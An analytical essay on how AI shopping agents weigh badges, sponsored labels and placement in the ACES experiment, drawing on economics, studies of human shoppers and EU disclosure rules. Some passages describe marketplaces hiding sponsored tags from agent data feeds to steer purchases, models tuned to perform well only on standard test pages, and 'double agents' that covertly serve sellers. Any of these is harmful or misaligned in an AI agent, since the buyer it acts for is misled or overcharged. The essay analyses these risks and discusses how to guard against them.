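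## Whether following these cues serves the buyer

An agent that favours products with badges and high ratings may be gullible, or it may be making sensible use of limited information. The argument that it is sensible has three premises.

1. In real shops, good products have badges and high ratings more often than poor ones do.
2. An agent can't handle the goods, so it has little better evidence of their quality.
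3. A buyer without better evidence should give weight to anything that tends to accompany quality.

If all three are true, an agent should prefer a lamp with an "Overall Pick" badge to a similar lamp without one. But these three points don't determine how strong the preference should be, and an agent that overrates a badge can cost its user money even if the badge is informative.

### What a random badge can prove

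ACES assigns badges at random, so they carry no information, but the agent can't know that. If badges in real shops usually go to good products, it is reasonable for the agent to follow them in ACES too. The badge's effect alone therefore doesn't prove that the agent is making a mistake.

The differences between models are better evidence. Suppose a shop gives its badge to the best of eight lamps with probability q, and otherwise to one of the other seven at random. By Bayes' rule, seeing the badge on a lamp should multiply a buyer's odds that it is the best by

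$$\frac{7q}{1-q}$$

A random badge has q = 1/8, which gives a factor of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged. A badge that is right half the time has a factor of 7. In ACES, the badge multiplies the odds that an agent picks a product by 2.9 for Claude Sonnet 4, 2.2 for GPT-4.1 and 6.7 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. If each agent's chance of picking a lamp equaled the probability it assigned to that lamp being the best, these factors would suit a badge that is right 29%, 24% and 49% of the time, respectively. This is a strong assumption, because an agent would do better to always pick the lamp it rated most likely to be the best. Still, a given shop's badge has only one success rate, so the three factors can't all suit it.

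Prices lead to the same conclusion without that assumption. If a $20 lamp gained the badge, GPT-4.1 would accept a price of about $33 for it, and Gemini 2.5 Flash would accept about $48. For any one buyer, at least one of those limits is wrong, and both may be. Gemini 2.5 Flash relies on the badge most, even though it made the fewest errors in the simple tests of price and rating. A need to make up for missing other details on the page therefore doesn't explain its reliance.

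Deference could also justify some position bias, since many shops list the most relevant products first. That would explain favouring the top-left corner, as GPT-4.1 does, but not the middle of the top row, which Claude Sonnet 4 favours.

Researchers could test this directly by telling the agent how the shop awards its badge. An agent that gave the same weight to a badge based on laboratory tests and to one awarded at random would be making a mistake, however real shops award their badges.

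### How shops award badges

For *These Deals Won't Last!* (2023), Bansal, Banerjee and Chakraborty recorded the badges on twelve Indian shopping sites, including Amazon's, twice a day for 45 days in 2021. About 43% of the 62,889 products had a badge at least once. On FirstCry, which sells baby products, products without badges had a higher average rating than those with badges, and the other sites showed a similar trend.

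This result is evidence against badges in general but weaker evidence against endorsements, because Bansal and colleagues compared products that had any badge, including "New", "Sale" and "Few Left", with products that had none. Shops have an obvious reason to put clearance badges on products that customers dislike.

Endorsements seem to serve the buyer better than the other cues do. Lill, Gallitz and colleagues (2026), in *How Platform Endorsement Shapes Consumer Search and Choice in Online Retail*, audited more than 200,000 Amazon search results over 50 days. About 1.3% of products had an endorsement such as "Amazon's Choice", and these tended to have lower prices and higher ratings. Amazon was also more likely to sell or deliver them itself.

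The first premise therefore seems to hold for this badge, if customer ratings are a fair guide to quality. They are an imperfect guide, because reviewers seldom compare a product with its rivals and some rate the delivery instead of the product.

An agent may also count the same evidence twice. It already favors a lamp for its low price and high rating, so if the shop awarded the badge for those same reasons, the badge adds no new information. The badge deserves extra weight only for what the shop knows and the page leaves out, such as how many buyers return the lamp. The agent can't tell how much the badge depends on such data.

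If badges reflected quality, two shops that sell the same product should often agree on whether to endorse it. Bansal and colleagues found only three pairs of shops that endorsed any of the same products. In those pairs, an average of about 5% of the products endorsed by either shop were endorsed by both. The 5% figure probably understates agreement, because it appears to include products that only one of the shops sells.

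A badge's meaning can also change while its name stays the same. In 2016, eBay dropped most customer reports from the criteria for its Top Rated Seller badge and added direct measures of what sellers do, as Hui, Jin and Liu (2022) describe in *Designing Quality Certificates*. A model that learned about the badge from older text would have kept treating it as a summary of customers' opinions.

Scarcity notices are the easiest cue to dismiss. Across three of the Indian shops, 46 products had a notice such as "Few Left" in all 90 snapshots. The agents in ACES gave scarcity notices little weight or counted them against the product, which probably does buyers little harm.

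### How people respond to the same badges

Lill and colleagues also ran an experiment on live Amazon pages, using a browser extension that could hide the badge or move it to another product. According to 190researchblog's *The Power of the Badge*, shoppers were 15.8 percentage points more likely to click a product with the badge and 11.6 points more likely to put it in the cart. When the badge was hidden or moved, the products that originally had it kept 53% of their lead in clicks and 42% of their lead in cart additions.

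The badge therefore accounts for about 7 points of each lead, and the products would have had the rest without it. Lill and colleagues caution that these estimates are uncertain. The ACES agents' choices shifted by 10 to 33 points for a product they otherwise picked 10% of the time. That looks like a larger effect, but the pages and starting rates differed too much for a close comparison.

People rely on badges much more when products are otherwise alike. Bansal and colleagues showed 203 people pairs of products with similar pictures, ratings and prices, only one of which had a badge. Between 65% and 88% chose the one with the badge, depending on the pair. On ABxLab's scale, that is an effect of 30 to 76 points, roughly what the more responsive models showed when ratings and prices were equal. The participants were answering a survey, not spending money, but people evidently also rely heavily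 on a badge when two products are nearly tied.

People also seem to rely less on a badge where it is less informative. The American Marketing Association's *When a Trust Badge Changes What Sellers Do* (2026) summarises research on eBay's redesigned badge. The badge swayed buyers less in product categories where its criteria fitted less well, although it was just as visible there. ACES can't show whether agents do the same, because its badge weights are averages over all categories.

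The same research weakens the premise that an agent has little evidence better than the badge. eBay already showed detailed seller ratings on profile pages, but very few buyers opened those pages. That is understandable, since reading takes people time, but an agent can read a profile, thirty reviews and a laboratory test in less time than a person needs for one of them. In ACES, the agent had only one screen to go on, so relying on the badge was more reasonable there than it would be for an agent free to look further.

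### Advertising as a sign of quality

The agents' penalty for sponsored tags needs a separate defence, because economists have a well-known argument for the opposite response. Phillip Nelson proposed in 1974 that spending on advertising can itself signal quality, even if the advertisement contains no information. *Price and Advertising Signals of Product Quality* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1984) turned his idea into a formal model in which repeat purchases play a crucial role.

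A simple version shows why. Let m be the profit on each sale, a the cost of winning one new customer through advertising, and R the number of times that customer ends up buying. Advertising separates good products from bad ones if

$$m R_{\text{bad}} < a \le m R_{\text{good}}$$

Suppose a tube of toothpaste earns its maker $1 and attracting a new customer through advertising costs $3. If customers who like the toothpaste buy ten tubes, a good brand gains $7 per customer. A bad brand sells each customer one tube and loses $2, so it doesn't advertise. A shopper who understands this can take the advertisement as a sign that the toothpaste is good.

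The argument applies better to toothpaste and toilet paper than to washing machines, which few people buy often enough to reward the maker. It also depends on how the marketplace charges for advertising. If a click costs 20 cents, a seller who makes one lamp sale per ten clicks pays $2 in advertising per sale, and a seller who makes one per fifty clicks pays $10. If each lamp earns $5 before advertising, only the first seller can afford to advertise. If the marketplace instead charges 10% of the price when a $20 lamp sells, both sellers pay $2 per sale and can advertise. The "sponsored: true" tag that an agent reads doesn't show which system the shop uses.

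eBay charged per sale in the period that Hui and Liu (2022) studied in *Quality Certificates Alleviate Consumer Aversion to Sponsored Search Advertising*. For two weeks in 2020, about 3.6 million visitors to its Australian site saw the label either as "Sponsored" or as "SPONSORED", with nothing else changed. The capital letters reduced clicks on advertised listings by 16.8% and the value of their sales by 16.4%. Buyers turned to other listings instead, and their total spending didn't change significantly.

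By this standard, the ACES agents seem to respond to the sponsored tag roughly as people do. The tag made them 11% to 21% less likely to choose a product they otherwise picked 10% of the time. But the eBay experiment only made an existing label easier to notice, so the full effect of a label on people may be larger.

Other markets show the reverse. *Are Consumers Averse to Sponsored Messages?* (Sahni and Zhang, 2020) reports an experiment with 3.3 million US search engine users, who preferred the version with more prominent advertisements. Newer websites were more likely to advertise, so the advertisements may have helped users discover them. Hui and Liu also cite an experiment on an Asian restaurant platform, where telling users that a listing was an advertisement made them more likely to call the restaurant.

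Hui and Liu suggest that the difference depends partly on how much the platform already knows. eBay has years of data on its sellers, so its unpaid ranking is good and a paid listing tends to push down something better. A platform knows less about a new restaurant, whose owner may have good private reasons to expect customers to return. If that is right, a modest penalty is sensible for staplers and mouse pads in a large shop but would be a mistake in a restaurant search.

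The size of GPT-4.1's penalty is harder to defend. On the ACES web page, the sponsored tag hurts a product about as much as losing 0.03 stars. In the data feed, it hurts about as much as losing 0.16 stars, even though the seller has paid for the same thing. The model may overlook some tags in screenshots, which would explain the gap. In that case, the larger penalty would better reflect how the model treats products when it detects the tag.

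For human buyers, a quality badge can offset the effect of a sponsored label. Putting the label in capital letters cut sales of advertised listings by 18.7% if they lacked eBay's quality badge and by 6.8% if they had it, though the smaller decline could not be distinguished from chance. In a revised version of the study, Hui, Liu and Thomadsen (2022) also use a technical fault that removed the badge from every eligible listing, and conclude that the badge raises sales more for advertised listings than for others. Buyers who distrust a paid listing can rely on the shop's own assurance. ACES does not establish whether AI agents combine the label and badge in this way.

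### What a marketplace gains

These responses affect how much a marketplace can earn. Take again the lamp that makes its seller $5 per sale and that agents pick 10% of the time when it is in the bottom row. The table, calculated from the ACES weights, shows the most its seller could pay per search for each of three changes.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row, with the sponsored tag | 74 cents | 49 cents | 4 cents |
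| Top row, with the tag hidden from the agent | 87 cents | 70 cents | 18 cents |
| Overall Pick badge, same place | 71 cents | 49 cents | $1.63 |

Hiding the sponsored tag is worth 13 to 21 cents per search. When GPT-4.1 shops from a data feed, hiding the tag can decide whether advertising to it is worthwhile. A seller who buys first place in the feed loses sales because of the tag. Without the tag, moving from last place to first would raise the lamp's selection rate from 10% to about 25%. A marketplace could hide the tag by leaving one field out of the feed, and human customers would see no difference.

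When the shopping agent is Claude or GPT-4.1, a marketplace would earn about as much from selling the badge as from selling a labelled place in the top row. When the agent is Gemini, it would earn about forty times as much from the badge. A marketplace could also profit without openly selling the badge, by favouring products that use its own warehouses, for which it collects delivery fees. Amazon's endorsements do lean toward products that Amazon sells or delivers, although reliable delivery may be the reason.

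With human customers, platforms also have incentives to label ads clearly and make their endorsements trustworthy. Sahni and Nair conclude from their restaurant research that platforms, advertisers and regulators all gain from clear labels, because users value them. Those interests no longer align if the buyer is an agent that marks a product down for its label. Endorsements can help a whole site if people trust them. *The Value of Platform Endorsement* reports a field experiment on a freelance marketplace in which showing endorsements increased purchases of both endorsed and unendorsed services. An agent told to buy one lamp will buy one lamp with or without endorsements, so a marketplace has less to gain from its trust.

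A marketplace that misuses its badge would also expect people to stop trusting the badge, but a model may keep responding to it the same way until its developer releases a new version. The developer may not know that the badge has become less reliable.

Allouah and colleagues expect traditional ways of making money from placement to work less well with AI shoppers, and suggest that platforms might instead optimise titles and pictures for sellers. Wadi and Ma also suggest that displayed attributes may come to matter more than placement. If these predictions are right, badges and descriptions would become more valuable to sell, and users would find them harder to recognise as advertising than a paid slot.

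Whether following these cues serves the buyer depends largely on who supplies the agent. LaMontagne, in *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets*, describes MIT researchers' distinction between "bowling-shoe" agents, which the platform lends to its customers, and "bring-your-own" agents, which the user controls. A platform can tell its own agent what to promote, so it has reason to hide labels only from outside agents, which it may also try to block. In March 2026, a federal judge in California temporarily barred Perplexity from using its shopping tool on Amazon, after allegations that the company had accessed the site without permission.

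### Disclosure rules and machine readers

Legislators wrote the main disclosure rules for human readers. In the EU, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive forbids traders to show paid results in a consumer's search without clearly disclosing the payment. In the US, the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive practices, which the Commission has long defined as those likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably about something that matters to their decision.

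Neither rule expressly covers a shop that labels an advertisement on its web page but leaves the label out of its data feed. A regulator could argue that the agent searches on the consumer's behalf, so misleading the agent misleads the consumer. Experiments like ACES would support part of that argument, because they show that the label changes what agents buy. The shop could answer that it didn't mislead its customer, who never saw the search results.

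In the opposite case, only the agent reads the label. Software can interpret a "sponsored" field marked "true", but the user may never learn that the chosen lamp was an advertisement. It is then doubtful that the shop has disclosed anything to the consumer, and the agent's provider may be better placed to tell them.

The EU may soon have more specific rules. On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act to tackle unfair online practices (*Making your online experience fairer*, 2026). The act would replace the directive and keep its substance. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), Article 10 would prohibit any trader from running an online interface that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. A feed without labels might count as distorting economic behaviour,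 since the consumer ends up paying for a different lamp.

If that reading failed, the proposal would still let the European Commission itself add practices to a list of banned designs without a new law. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog expects arguments over how far that power may go. The Commission could also fine traders up to 6% of their worldwide turnover for widespread infringements.

Two articles of the proposed Digital Fairness Act cover software that concludes contracts for consumers. Dolejš reports in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act* that a trader offering such a system would have to give users clear tools for setting its parameters. On first use, the customer would choose whether to confirm every contract, only certain kinds, or none. Before asking for approval, the agent would have to state the price and the seller's identity, among other things. Christoph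 Busch, a lawyer at Osnabrück whose work the Commission's impact assessment cites, calls these articles the most innovative part of the proposal. One aim is to keep agents from becoming "double agents" that serve other interests while appearing to serve the buyer.

These duties fall on whoever supplies the agent. They would help a user whose agent also serves someone else's interests more than one whose agent serves only the user but has received an incomplete feed. Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions, and the rules would apply only a year after the act enters into force. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) leave open whether the act can protect consumers well where AI agents are involved.

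### What a public profile would tell a buyer

Allouah and colleagues propose dashboards that would show each model's cue weights, measured on standard web pages and data feeds. Few shoppers would read a table of logit weights, but a consumer organisation could convert the weights into dollar amounts, and some of these would be easy to act on. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 would be as likely to pick a $43 lamp in the top row as a matching $20 lamp in the bottom row. A buyer gets nothing for the extra $23 and might reasonably choose another AI model, or ask for the cheapest lamp that meets certain requirements.

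A profile could also show which instructions work, something no user could learn from a few purchases. If the EU's proposal forces providers to offer settings, measuring a profile under each one would show whether they have any effect.

Marketplaces and sellers could also use the profiles to find out which models follow a badge most closely. Unlike a person buying one lamp, though, they can already run such tests themselves, and they have the money and motive to do so. Publishing the profiles would therefore help buyers more than sellers, unless developers tuned their models to behave well only on the standard test pages. Evaluators could guard against that by changing the pages periodically.

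A profile can't show how much weight a badge deserves, because that depends on the shop. Bansal and colleagues ask marketplaces to explain how they assign badges, and a buyer would need that information alongside the profile. If a shop could show that its badge went to the best of eight lamps 30% of the time, the badge should multiply a lamp's odds of being the best by 3. Claude Sonnet 4's factor of 2.9 would be about right, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's factor of 6.7 would be more than twice what it should be.
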